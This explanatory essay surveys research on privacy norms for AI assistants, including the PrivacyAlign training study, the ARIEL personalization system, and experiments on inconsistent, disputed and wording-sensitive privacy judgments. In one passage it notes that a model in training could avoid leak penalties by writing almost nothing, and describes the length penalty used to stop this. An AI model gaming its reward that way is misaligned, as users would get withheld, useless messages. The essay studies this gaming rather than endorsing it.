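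The finished dataset has 1,350 pairs of messages and 3,516 annotations, with 200 of the pairs reserved for testing. All of the annotators had university degrees and spoke fluent English, and they lived in more than 20 countries. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that this group doesn't represent users worldwide. (Whether a crowd's judgments amount to norms at all is a separate dispute.)

### How far the annotators agreed

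Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who answer at random will sometimes agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people check the same 100 emails for leaks. Each marks 50, and they give the same answer on 80. By chance they would both say "leak" on 25 emails and both say "no leak" on 25, so pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. Suppose they then check the emails for omissions, and each marks only 10. Chance agreement is higher, at 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, because both usually say "no omission". If they agree on 84 emails, kappa is only 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11.

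The results for PrivacyAlign are close to these two cases.

| Judgment | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which message is better | 78.1% | 0.606 |
| Whether a message leaks | 78.4% | 0.558 |
| Whether a message omits something relevant | 75.8% | 0.120 |

Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa for omissions largely to their rarity, since annotators marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting anything. Rarity explains why kappa and raw agreement diverge, but it doesn't make the omission labels reliable. The published rates imply that when one annotator reports an omission in a message, another agrees only about 25% of the time, compared with about 80% for leaks. Annotators disagreed about omissions partly because they didn't see the agent's search results or memories, so they mostly noticed an omission only if the other message included the missing detail.

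In the email about the holiday, people would probably agree that naming the friend's disease is a leak, but they may agree much less on whether the organiser needs to know that he can't manage hills.

### From labels to a reward

To train a model, the researchers need a score for messages that no human has read. They get it from an AI judge. They give the judge the scenario, the two messages that people annotated, and everything the annotators wrote about them, and it compares two new messages for the same scenario. They instruct it to treat the annotations as guidance and not as the truth, because annotators disagree and make mistakes.

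For each scenario, the model in training writes four messages, and the judge compares every pair on a scale from −2 to +2. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case it favours whichever message comes first. A message's reward is its average score against the other three. For example, in four drafts to the holiday organiser, one says only that the friend isn't coming, one adds that he is unwell, one names Parkinson's disease, and one is too vague to be useful. If the plain draft scores +1, +2 and +1 against the others, its reward is about 1.33. If the draft that names the disease scores −2, −1 and −1, its reward is about −1.33. Training then makes the model more likely to write drafts like the plain one and less likely to write drafts that name the disease.

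A model could learn to avoid leaks by writing almost nothing. To prevent this, the researchers subtract up to four points from any message less than half as long as the annotated ones. They also tell the judge to call it a tie if one message is unacceptable because it leaks and the other because it omits something essential. These choices are sensible, but the researchers made them, so the balance the model learns between privacy and usefulness only partly reflects the public's judgment.

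The researchers also trained a separate reward model to predict the annotators' preferences and leak labels. It chose the right verdict on 77% to 83% of the test pairs. They left the omission labels out of its training because there were so few of them, and the agents trained with it withheld more of the useful information.

### What the training achieved

The researchers trained three small models and tested them on the 200 reserved scenarios. A message is "clean" if it leaks no information and omits nothing relevant. These are the results with an ordinary prompt and the reward based on annotations.

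| Model | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, after training | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 63.0% | 49.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 40.8% | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

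The training clearly reduced leaks, nearly halving them in two of the models. It helped much less with omissions, which increased in both Qwen models. About two-thirds of the best trained model's messages still had a leak, an omission or both. GPT-5.5, a much more capable OpenAI model without this training, did far better, but it was also one of the two AI judges that produced these figures, which gave it an advantage.

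Human labels worked better than an automated alternative. An earlier method, CI-RL, rewards a model for including certain strings and penalises it for including others, using lists that GPT-4 wrote. A model can avoid the penalty by paraphrasing a secret. About 5% of the examples also contradict themselves, such as one that both requires and forbids "250 attendees". Training Nemotron this way raised its share of clean messages to only 21.9%.

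Improvements on other tests were uneven. On PrivacyLens, Nemotron's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3%, but the Qwen models' rates fell by only about two points. On CIMemories, a test of what agents reveal from stored memories, violations fell by 8.0 points for Nemotron, 6.4 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Qwen3-4B. Both tests use labels that AI models generated, and some of the labels are strange, so it is hard to know how much a better score means. In one PrivacyLens scenario, for example, a woman asks her assistant to send a fertility clinic the details it needs, and the labels treat her available dates as sensitive.

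Every figure in the table depends on the AI judges, so the researchers labelled 60 messages themselves and compared the judges' answers on leaks with their own. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.45 when the judges saw no annotations and 0.54 when they saw annotations of the other message in the pair. The second setup is closest to how the researchers use the judges. The annotators' majority verdict scored 0.62, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.59 without any annotations and 0.67 with them. Sixty messages are too few to make small differences reliable, but a strong model may already predict the researchers' judgments about as well as a small group of annotators does.

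This check also treats the researchers as right whenever they disagree with the annotators. The annotators' judgments then serve only as evidence of what counts as a privacy violation, which fits awkwardly with the researchers' own view that human judgment helps define one.

### Learning one person's rules

PrivacyAlign combines the judgments of many people, but an agent could instead learn from its own user's past decisions. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this called ARIEL. If a user has let a bank see their full Social Security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that they would also let the bank see part of the number for the same purpose.

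To draw such inferences, a language model first ranks types of information by how sensitive the user seems to find them, recipients by trust, senders by authority, and the conditions of sharing by how protective they are. It bases these rankings on the user's past decisions and fills the gaps with general social knowledge. For each new request, ARIEL looks for past requests that differ from it in at most one respect. It applies a past approval if the new request is no more sensitive or risky, and a past refusal if the new request is no less so. If several past decisions apply, it follows the majority. If none applies, or there is a tie, it asks the user.

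Flemings and colleagues tested this on existing surveys, including one on voice assistants by Abdi and colleagues. They gave the system 60 of each person's answers and had it predict 10 more. They measured success with the *F1 score*, which is high only if the system approves most of the requests a user would approve and few that the user would refuse.

They also tested how well general norms predict individuals' judgments by giving language models the rules that the original researchers had extracted from the same survey. The three leading models they tried scored 58% to 59% on approvals with these rules, and 79% to 82% when given the person's own past answers instead. Approvals are hard to predict from the general rules for voice assistants because nearly all of those rules are prohibitions, but the past answers also raised the models' scores on refusals, from 71–74% to about 91%. A rule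 that fits the public on average can therefore be a poor guide to what a particular user wants.

ARIEL's headline result is a 40.6% reduction in error on a survey about student data. GPT-5 scored 74.4% on approvals when it read the past answers without ARIEL and could decline to decide. With ARIEL it scored 84.8%, so the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 25.6 points to 15.2. However, ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests, while GPT-5 alone decided 2,961. On the requests that ARIEL decided, GPT-5 alone scored 82.0% when it read the past answers and could not decline. On those requests, ARIEL therefore improved the score by 2.8 points, which reduced the error by about 16%.

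Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from leaving difficult requests to the user. This is useful because asking is safer than guessing. But ARIEL would have referred 47% of the requests about student data and 24% of those about voice assistants to the user, and people who are constantly asked questions may stop reading them. Some errors would remain even with perfect logic. For example, one person refused to share bank details with a finance app for making transactions, but agreed when the request gave no purpose.

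ARIEL also assumes that the information belongs to the user. The woman with the holiday email may be very open about her own health, and an assistant that learned from her habits could conclude that her friend's diagnosis is fine to share. If it were unsure, it would ask her, but in neither case would it ask her friend.

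## Whether privacy judgments agree within and between people

An assistant that learns from its user's past decisions, as ARIEL does, works well only if those decisions are consistent. A rule for the whole public also requires different people to agree. Experiments suggest that most people are fairly consistent about their own data, but that two people judging the same disclosure often disagree.

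### Consistency within one person

Economists use the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) to test whether a person's choices are consistent. A person who picks A when B was available reveals that they like A at least as much as B. GARP allows any preferences, but if one such choice, or a chain of them, ranks A at least as high as B, no other choice may rank B strictly above A.

Suppose a man has two personal reports, one about his body fat and one about his intelligence. He wants as few people as possible to see each, but he can shrink one report's audience only by enlarging the other's. He faces this choice twice, with a different rate of exchange between the two audiences each time.

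| Problem | Viewers he chooses (body, intelligence) | Viewers he could have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 and 10 | 10 and 45 |
| Second | 10 and 80 | 45 and 10 |

His first choice shows that he likes "80 and 10" at least as much as "10 and 45". He must also prefer "10 and 45" to "10 and 80", because fewer people see his intelligence report. His first choice therefore implies that he prefers "80 and 10" to "10 and 80". By the same reasoning, his second choice implies the opposite. No set of preferences could produce both choices, so he violates GARP.

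In *Revealed Privacy Preferences*, Lee and Weber (2025) ran this test with real reports. Participants chose how many people at two Zurich universities would see their intelligence score and their body composition, along with their name and photograph. Sixteen problems required a trade-off like the one above. The choices had consequences, because the researchers later drew one combination at random and, if the participant had agreed to the price, showed each report to the number of people it specified.

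In this test, 63% of participants chose consistently, which is similar to the rates in studies of other kinds of choice. The standard is demanding, since Lee and Weber (2023) calculate in their *Online Appendix for Revealed Privacy Preferences* that somebody choosing at random would violate GARP at least 96% of the time over just eight of the problems. They also gave a separate group similar problems about losing money, and only about 44% were perfectly consistent, so privacy doesn't seem to confuse people more than money does.

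Putting a price on privacy was harder. For each of 40 combinations of viewers, participants named the lowest payment they would accept, from nothing to 40 Swiss francs. Someone who wants few viewers contradicts himself if he asks for 10 francs to show a report to 80 people but 20 francs to show it to 40. Participants who had violated GARP lost much more money through such inconsistencies than the others did, 260% more in an earlier version of the study (Weber and Lee, 2018). Only a third of participants were consistent in both tasks, so a developer would probably learn more by asking people to choose between uses of their data than by asking what the data is worth to them.

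For each of the 37% who violated GARP, no ranking can reproduce all their choices, so a system that learns from those choices has to disregard some. The experiment also covered only people's own information. A person could be consistent about their own reports and still have no settled view about a friend's diagnosis.

### Disagreement about the same disclosure

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, asked 169 Americans at what point a disclosure becomes unacceptable. They took 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens in which somebody shares private information against the usual norms, and had an AI model write nine versions of each message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identification. In one scenario, the sender tells a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who survived domestic violence. The least revealing version says only that an unnamed friend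 has a healthier routine. The most revealing names her and describes where she jogs, which meeting she attended and her first therapy session.

Each participant judged about ten scenarios from one role, as the sender, subject or recipient of the message. Roughly half the participants read that the sender was sharing the information personally, and the rest read that the sender's AI assistant was sending it automatically. They answered yes or no when asked whether they would be comfortable with each version.

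Participants accepted fewer of the more detailed and identifying versions. They accepted some versions and rejected others in 72% of cases, and rejected all nine in only 13%, even though every scenario broke a norm. A rule that forbids a whole topic would therefore block some messages that the people involved accept.

Participants' roles made no detectable difference to how much they accepted overall, but did affect what bothered them. When senders shared their own information, recipients minded extra detail less than senders did. When the information was about someone else, recipients minded names less than senders did, while subjects minded them about as much as senders. This is mildly encouraging for the friend with Parkinson's disease, because people who imagined being the sender were, on average, about as protective as people who imagined being the subject.

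Having an AI share participants' information also had no detectable overall effect, but participants accepted fewer of the messages that identified them by name when an AI did the sharing. When they imagined sharing the information themselves, being named made no detectable difference.

| Participant's role | Versions affected | Change in acceptance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sender of own information | Fully identified, with little or moderate detail | Down 24 points |
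| Recipient of the sender's own information | All fully identified versions | Down 28 to 30 points |
| Recipient of information about someone else | All fully identified versions | Down 13 to 15 points |
| Recipient of information about someone else | Unidentified, with moderate or high detail | Up 14 to 16 points |
| Sender or subject, when the information is about someone else | None detected | – |

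These shifts are less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Only about 28 people judged each combination of role and delegation, and each person rated multiple scenarios, but the further analysis treats each scenario as separate evidence. A few unusually strict people in one group could lower that group's acceptance across all the scenarios. The main models have a similar weakness because they allow people to differ in overall acceptance, but not in how strongly they react to names.

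The email about the walking holiday has to name the friend, because the organiser needs to know who isn't coming. If it also mentions his health, it is a fully identified message, the kind participants accepted least often when the information was about someone else.

Participants also disagreed a great deal with each other. Two people who judged the same scenario in the same role, with the same kind of sender, gave the same answer on an average of 59% of the versions, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. One person's answers about two different scenarios matched on 64%, so knowing who was answering helped predict the answers slightly more than knowing the scenario. This may be partly because all the scenarios involved a breach of norms and may have differed less than everyday situations do.

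By comparison, Tamber and colleagues' annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether a message leaked. But Guo and colleagues' nine versions are finely graded, so they are bound to include more borderline cases.

An average can conceal this kind of disagreement. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, had 677 people from 45 countries rate how private texts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The 250 texts included emails, restaurant reviews and posts about mental health. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa but also works when each person rates only some of the items. Alpha was 0.39 for the whole group and averaged 0.54 for pairs of people. People may have disagreed partly because the question didn't specify who would receive the text, so they could imagine different recipients.

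AI models nevertheless matched the average rating well. In a follow-up, *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026), a small model scored 0.737 against the average rating but only 0.514 against individual ratings. If half of a group rated a text 1 and the other half rated it 5, a model that answered 3 would match the average perfectly but agree with nobody. A developer can therefore train a model to predict average opinion accurately even when people share no norm.

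### Beliefs about what other people think

Some of the agreement in a survey may also misrepresent what people actually think. In *pluralistic ignorance*, people privately dislike a practice but go along with it because they believe everyone else approves. Suppose eight of the ten members of a walking club dislike it when people pass on each other's diagnoses, but each thinks the others don't mind. If a survey asks whether this is acceptable in the club, all ten might say yes, which would look like a strong norm even though most members dislike the practice.

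In *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance*, Rader (2023) looked for this effect in an experiment with 746 American adults who had no technical background. Each participant considered one use of a phone, said whether they thought it was OK, and guessed what percentage of people in their area would agree.

| Use of the phone | Participants who thought it was OK | Average guess about others |
|---|---|---|
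| As an alarm clock | 98% | 69% |
| As a cookbook | 96% | 62% |
| Letting it track one's location | 72% | 50% |

Participants underestimated approval, which is the opposite of the error in pluralistic ignorance. Some of the gap may come from people who had no idea and chose a number near the middle. (Rader calls these guesses "normative expectations", but they are beliefs about other people's opinions.)

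Participants then read about somebody like themselves whose phone could infer something about them from the same use. The alarm could reveal how often they overslept, the cookbook could reveal how healthy they were, and the location data could reveal how often they visited the toilet. Rader varied whether most or few local people used their phones this way, and whether most or few approved. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely this person was to use their phone this way too.

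When most people both did it and approved of it, the rating was about 1.4 points higher than when few did either. Approval alone raised the rating by 0.8 points, although the evidence was weak. Common use alone had no detectable effect. Participants' own willingness did not rise when they read that others approved. Their willingness depended more on the inference, averaging 6.4 for the alarm and 3.5 for location tracking.

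Rader interprets the results as consistent with pluralistic ignorance, because participants were worried about privacy in general but expected people to follow the crowd. The evidence is indirect because participants never said whether they approved of the inferences or thought others did, so the experiment can't establish that they were wrong about each other on that point. But it suggests that people can misjudge others' approval by 20 or 30 percentage points, and that information about others affects what people expect someone to do.

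A survey that asks what "people" find acceptable could therefore pick up these mistakes. Researchers can reduce the risk by asking respondents separately what they themselves find acceptable and what they think others do, and basing any rule on the first answer. Rader also warns against publicising how many people use an invasive technology, since this can make them seem to approve of it. Publicising what they privately think would be better.

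### Differences between countries

In *When Do Data Collection and Use Become a Matter of Concern?*, Vitak, Liao and colleagues (2023) surveyed 329 Americans and 511 Dutch people in 2019. Respondents gave roughly 25,000 ratings of vignettes that varied who used their data, what kind and how much, what they inferred and why.

Dutch respondents were less concerned than their national average when the police or local government used the data, or when the purpose was to fight crime or terrorism. Americans were more concerned than their own average in all four cases. The amount of data had a detectable effect only on Americans' concern. But both groups were more concerned than average about their employer's human resources department, personalised advertising and a national database of citizens, and less concerned about using data to improve traffic.

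Differences between the samples may explain some of this. The Dutch respondents were representative of their country, while the Americans came from Mechanical Turk and were ten years younger on average. About two-thirds of the Americans had a university degree, compared with 41% of the Dutch. Dutch also has no exact equivalent of "appropriate", so the researchers used *gerechtvaardigd*, which puts more emphasis on legality, and based the comparison on concern instead. A developer asking people in different countries which data flows are "appropriate" would face the same translation problem.

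*Citizens Around the World Have Similar Data Privacy Preferences, At Least Relatively*, by the Technology Policy Institute, draws on estimates from twelve countries and emphasises similarity in people's relative preferences. This is compatible with the Dutch and American results, since people in two countries can broadly agree on which uses are worst and still differ about the police. American answers could therefore be a poor guide to Dutch opinion on a practice such as reporting worrying conversations to the authorities.

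### Majorities that contradict each other

Majority opinions may be inconsistent with each other even if every respondent is consistent. Suppose a developer asks 300 people three questions about the woman's assistant and the message in her inbox.

| Respondents | May an assistant use whatever its user supplies? | Did the user supply the diagnosis? | May the assistant use the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
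| 100 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100 people | Yes | No | No |
| 100 people | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (200) | Yes (200) | No (200) |

The first group accepts the rule, believes it applies here, and accepts the result. The second group accepts the rule but rejects the result, because it thinks that letting an assistant into an inbox isn't the same as supplying every message in it. The third group thinks she supplied the message but rejects both the rule and the result, perhaps because other people's secrets need more protection. Each group's answers are consistent, but taken question by question, a majority accepts the rule, a majority agrees that it applies, and a majority rejects the result that follows.

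This is the *discursive dilemma*. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces its modern study to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on courts with several judges. A majority of judges may find that there was a valid contract, and a majority that the defendant broke it, while a different majority finds the defendant not liable. The problem also arises outside courts. List (2012) describes it as a generalisation of Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. GARP rules out the same kind of cycle in one person's choices.

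Because of this dilemma, the outcome can depend on how a developer uses public opinion, even when each method follows a two-thirds majority of the same 300 people. The assistant may use the diagnosis if the developer asks people to vote on general principles and writes those into a constitution, but it may not if the developer trains it on people's verdicts about particular messages.

*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) describes two solutions that List and Pettit identified. A *premise-based* procedure deduces the answer to the third question from the majority's answers to the first two, which in this case permits something that two-thirds of people oppose. A *conclusion-based* procedure asks only about the outcome. It follows the majority's verdict on the diagnosis but gives no agreed reason for it, so it provides little guidance when the next message concerns a friend's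 debts.

*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) acknowledges that it is unclear how often majority votes on logically related questions contradict each other outside textbooks. This seems likely to happen with privacy rules, because people can easily endorse a broad principle but disagree about what counts as "supplying" or "consenting". A developer can check by asking the same people about both the principle and some cases it covers.

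### Personal settings, local norms and supermajorities

Personal settings are a natural response to disagreement about users' own data, because a user who doesn't care who knows about her health can say so without affecting anyone else. But Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a few general settings won't be enough. No participant drew the same boundary in every scenario, and age and attitudes to AI didn't predict where people drew it. Even participants' need for privacy, measured by questionnaire, mattered only when a message identified someone. For fully identified messages about other people, estimated acceptance was 25% among participants with a low need for privacy and 15% among those with a high need. For unidentified messages, it was just over 70% in both groups.

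Settings work much less well for the friend's diagnosis. If the woman's settings apply, she decides how much of his privacy to give up. Guo and colleagues argue that users should not have sole authority over other people's information, especially when the stakes are high. But the friend may have no account with the company, and so no settings of his own, and a register of people who want their health kept secret would reveal something about them. An assistant could follow whichever person has the stricter settings. This would protect him in the holiday email, but it would be a terrible rule if he collapsed while visiting her and a paramedic needed to know his condition.

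Local norms are more promising where countries clearly differ, as they may over police access, but they don't remove most of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States and still agreed on only 59% of versions. In Meisenbacher and colleagues' survey, agreement was only modestly higher among North Americans (0.49) and Europeans (0.45) than among all participants (0.39), and it was lower among Africans (0.31).

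When a third party is involved, it may also be unclear whose local norms apply. The woman could be American, her friend Dutch and the organiser Austrian. Using the norms of a smaller community doesn't solve this. Members of her walking club may usually talk frankly about illness, but that is no reason to apply that norm to a friend who never joined.

A supermajority rule can prevent the contradiction in the table. Suppose a statement needs the support of more than two-thirds of respondents to pass. If all three conflicting statements passed, fewer than a third of respondents would reject each one. Those rejecting at least one would then make up less than the whole group, so somebody would have to accept all three. This can't happen if every respondent is consistent. The required threshold rises with the number of statements that conflict only when taken together. It is more than three-quarters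 for four statements and more than nine-tenths for ten. Dietrich and List (2007) prove more general conditions of this kind in *Judgment Aggregation By Quota Rules*.

The guarantee depends on respondents being consistent, and more than a third of Lee and Weber's participants were inconsistent even in a simple task. A high threshold also leaves many questions unanswered. In the example, each majority is exactly two-thirds, so none of the three statements passes and the developer has no rule. The developer must then choose the assistant's default behavior, which matters more as disagreement grows.

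A supermajority can also outvote the person the data describes. Most respondents don't have Parkinson's disease and have little to lose from a rule about disclosing it. If 90% of them would let an assistant mention a friend's illness, the friend could still be among the 10% who wouldn't. A high threshold protects him only if support for disclosure falls below it and the assistant says nothing by default.

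*Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that when people's opinions differ widely, the best action for a model may be to do nothing. In the holiday email, that would mean leaving out the diagnosis, which would barely affect the organiser. If the organiser later needs a medical reason to refund the friend's deposit, the assistant can suggest that the woman ask her friend what she may tell the organiser.

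## How wording, defaults and question order change the answers

Lee and Weber's participants were fairly consistent when every problem had the same format, but only a third stayed consistent once the researchers also asked for prices. Other experiments have reworded a question, changed its position, or altered what happens if people do nothing. Answers about privacy often change as a result, even when the choice is the same.

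One explanation is that many people have no answer until somebody asks. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein (2015), in *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*, review evidence that people are unsure what will happen to their data and how much they would mind. They therefore look to the situation for cues. Some cues are sensible, such as whether the government regulates the company, but others, such as the look of a web page, may have nothing to do with the risk.

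Suppose a man taking a survey has to say whether an assistant may tell a holiday organiser that a friend has Parkinson's disease, and he has never thought about this before. If the previous question was about a walker who collapsed on a mountain, he may think of safety and sincerely say yes, but he may say no just as sincerely if it was about a leak of medical records.

If a respondent already held a view, the effect of the previous question would be a measurement error, which researchers could reduce by asking in several ways and averaging the results. If he forms his view on the spot, averaging can't recover an earlier view, and whoever wrote the questionnaire has supplied part of any rule based on his answer. Most cases probably fall in between, because people bring some lasting attitudes, such as a dislike of advertising, to questions they have never considered.

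### Selling privacy and buying it

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested with real money whether people's privacy choices depend on the option they start with. At a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, research assistants offered women entering two clothing stores a gift card for completing a short survey. The survey was a decoy, and the experiment measured which card the women took. A $10 card kept their purchases anonymous, while a $12 card linked their purchases to their names. Some women received one card and could swap it for the other, and the rest chose between the two.

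| Starting point | Shoppers | Chose the anonymous card |
|---|---|---|
| Received the $10 anonymous card | 71 | 52.1% |
| No card yet, anonymous card described first | 83 | 42.2% |
| No card yet, anonymous card described second | 60 | 26.7% |
| Received the $12 identified card | 62 | 9.7% |

The starting point should make no difference to a consistent person. If *w* is a shopper's wealth and *u* measures how much she likes an outcome, she is comparing *u*(*w* + 12, identified) with *u*(*w* + 10, anonymous) in every row of the table, and she should choose the option with the larger value each time. Swapping was easy because both kinds of card were within reach. Since the researchers assigned shoppers to the groups at random, differences in taste are very unlikely to explain a gap of 42 percentage points. The effect of the order of description is less certain, because a difference as large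 as the one observed would appear about one time in eighteen if order didn't matter.

The study also reports that people demanded 5.47 times as much to give up privacy as they would pay to get it, compared with an average ratio of 2.92 for ordinary private goods. However, nobody at the mall named a price. Acquisti and colleagues assumed that shoppers who chose anonymity valued it at $2 and that the others valued it at nothing. This gives an average of $1.04 among the women who started with the anonymous card and $0.19 among those who started with the identified one, and 1.04 / 0.19 is 5.47. (Without the rounding it is about 5.4.)

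The ratio depends heavily on that assumption. A shopper who gave up anonymity for $2 may have valued it at any amount below $2. If all such shoppers valued it at $1, the averages would be $1.52 and $1.10, and the ratio would be only 1.4. So the comparison with other goods is weak evidence that privacy is unusual. The percentages in the table are much stronger evidence, because they record what people actually took.

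For *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would demand $80 to allow access to it. Respondents also demanded significantly more when the question mentioned health information than when it mentioned demographic information. Mentioning health may have reminded people of something they would want to consider, so this second effect isn't necessarily a mistake.

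The usual explanation for such gaps is that people mind losing something more than they value gaining it. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor whom Acquisti and colleagues quote, suggests another. Sellers may name a high price to signal that their dignity isn't for sale, and buyers a low one because they refuse to accept that they have to pay for full privacy. On that view, both groups are partly protesting against the question. (What low prices for data mean is a separate dispute.)

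An AI company could ask its users what they would pay each month to keep their conversations out of training, or what discount they would want to allow it. The first question would probably produce the lower figure, so a company that wanted permission would have an incentive to ask that one.

### Defaults

The card a shopper received was a kind of default, since she kept it unless she acted. Defaults on real services have similar effects. Acquisti and colleagues report in their review that the share of Facebook profiles in the Carnegie Mellon University network that publicly showed the user's high school had been falling for several years. It then roughly doubled between 2009 and 2010, after Facebook changed the default visibility of that field. Facebook did not change the default for birthdays, and the share of profiles showing them fell from over 80% in 2005 to under 20% in 2011.

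People keep default settings because it is convenient and because they often interpret them as recommendations. If an AI developer trains on conversations by default and then counts the users who leave the setting on, the count largely reflects the developer's choice of default rather than users' preferences. Consent also depends on how companies ask for it. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study of the notices that websites show under European data-protection law, concludes that regulators need to specify how companies obtain consent, as well as require it.

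A survey question can also imply a default. "Should the assistant be allowed to read your friend's messages?" suggests that the assistant normally can't, while "Should the assistant be stopped from reading them?" suggests that it normally can. Respondents who aren't sure may go with the implied default.

### The look of the page

In *Strangers on a Plane*, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) studied cues that don't change the choice itself. They asked participants whether they had done various embarrassing or illegal things and counted the admissions. Random assignment made the groups similar, so a higher rate of admissions in one group suggests that its members were more willing to disclose.

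In the first experiment, 890 visitors to the *New York Times* website took a test of their ethics. Half answered directly whether they had done each of a list of things. The other half rated how unethical each one was, using one scale if they had done it and another if they hadn't, so they disclosed the same fact indirectly. The indirect format raised admissions of cheating on taxes from 12.9% to 21.7% and of making false insurance claims from 2.6% to 6.2%. It raised the average across nine intrusive questions from 19% to 24%, but made no detectable difference on seven less intrusive ones.

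John and colleagues say this made people 1.48 times more likely to admit to intrusive behaviour. That figure is the average of the ratios for the nine questions, so rare behaviours count as much as common ones. The overall rate of admissions was about 1.26 times higher.

The second experiment changed only the appearance of the page. Two hundred students answered 15 intrusive questions on a laptop. One version of the page had the university's crest and a formal title, another was plain, and a third had a cartoon devil and the title "How BAD Are U???" Students admitted to 17% of the behaviours on the formal page, 21% on the plain one and 28% on the one with the devil, even though thirty other students had judged the devil page much less secure than the formal one. The real risk was probably the same on every page, because all participants had read that Carnegie Mellon researchers were running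 the survey.

These results concern admissions, whereas a specification would normally use judgments about what is acceptable. The third experiment came closer to measuring those by asking 180 students to rate how intrusive each question was on a four-point scale. The average was 2.2 on the formal page and 2.1 on the casual one, a statistically significant but tiny difference. The content of the question affected judgments far more, with intrusive questions averaging 2.8 and tame ones 1.5. The same change of design raised admissions on the intrusive questions from 26% to 33%, so disclosure seems easier to influence than judgment.

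All of these participants were revealing their own secrets. John and colleagues suggest that future research could test whether such cues also affect people's willingness to reveal other people's secrets. Writing a rule about the friend's diagnosis would require that evidence.

### What people read beforehand

In the fourth experiment, 769 people did a sorting task before answering the questions about their behaviour. They sorted either photographs of fish, by whether the species was endangered, or screenshots of emails, by whether they were phishing (fraudulent requests for passwords and the like). The casual page again produced more admissions among people who had sorted fish, 33% compared with 29%, but the two pages produced similar rates among those who had sorted emails. The evidence that the sorting task changed the casual page's effect only just passes the usual statistical test, and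 that effect was small among people who had sorted fish.

If the finding is right, answering a privacy survey puts people in a different frame of mind from using an assistant. This could be an advantage, since someone thinking about privacy may notice risks that a hurried user misses. But John and colleagues caution that reminding people of privacy doesn't necessarily improve their decisions, because they may already have been too worried. PrivacyAlign's annotators were instructed to put privacy first, so they had been strongly reminded of it. Survey answers can't determine which state of mind should count, so the developer has to decide.

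Reassurance can also remind people of privacy risks. Acquisti and colleagues cite research in which promises of confidentiality often made people less willing to answer sensitive questions. *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (American Marketing Association, 2023) summarises a field experiment by Aaron Brough and others in which prominent, detailed privacy protections drove customers away. The name comes from the idea that bulletproof glass in a house makes a visitor worry about the neighbourhood. A vignette that lists several safeguards may worry people in the same way. This might partly explain why safeguards raised ratings so little in Tran and colleagues' survey of ChatGPT users.

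People may also judge a practice by comparing it with the last one they saw. In *Beyond the Privacy Paradox*, Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti (2018) separated the effect of how much protection people have from the effect of a change they notice. Their summary, *The paradox of wanting privacy but behaving as if it didn't matter*, describes a study in which participants took two surveys. In the first, some had strong protection, while others read that the researchers would link their answers to their email addresses and share them with outsiders. In the second, everyone had the same medium protection, which was a decrease for the first group and an increase for the other.

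The actual level of protection and the apparent change both influenced participants' decisions. The level mattered less and the change mattered more when they made real disclosures than when they only said what they would do. That is fairly good news for surveys, because it suggests that hypothetical answers depend more on the actual protection than real decisions do. But Hermes, Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) repeated the study with students in Germany, in *Objective versus Relative Risk in Privacy Decision Making*, and found that the apparent change influenced what the students said they would disclose but not what they disclosed. They suspect that the students were more protective of their privacy than the original participants, who were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. The two studies leave it unclear how much comparisons distort stated answers.

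The smart-home survey by Apthorpe and colleagues may be vulnerable to this effect because it always showed recipients without conditions before showing the conditions. "With the owner's consent" therefore came across as an improvement on a flow participants had just rated, which could have raised the ratings for consent. Showing vignettes in random order, as the Belgian smartwatch survey did, stops any one vignette from always benefiting from its position, but earlier vignettes can still affect each person's ratings.

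### What survives rewording

Wording can change how many people give an answer without changing which answer is more common. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published on the website Our World in Data, compares five American surveys about AI. In a Pew Research Center poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose an answer in the middle. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite. The positive share was nearly four times as large in the second poll, but negative views were more common in all five surveys.

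These surveys asked about AI in general, not uses of personal data, so they don't show that Americans object to any particular data flow. They also ran at different times between March and October 2026 and asked about different things (concern, harm, effects on society), so wording doesn't explain all of the variation. Opinion in these surveys was lopsided, but on a question that divides people evenly, a much smaller effect could reverse the result.

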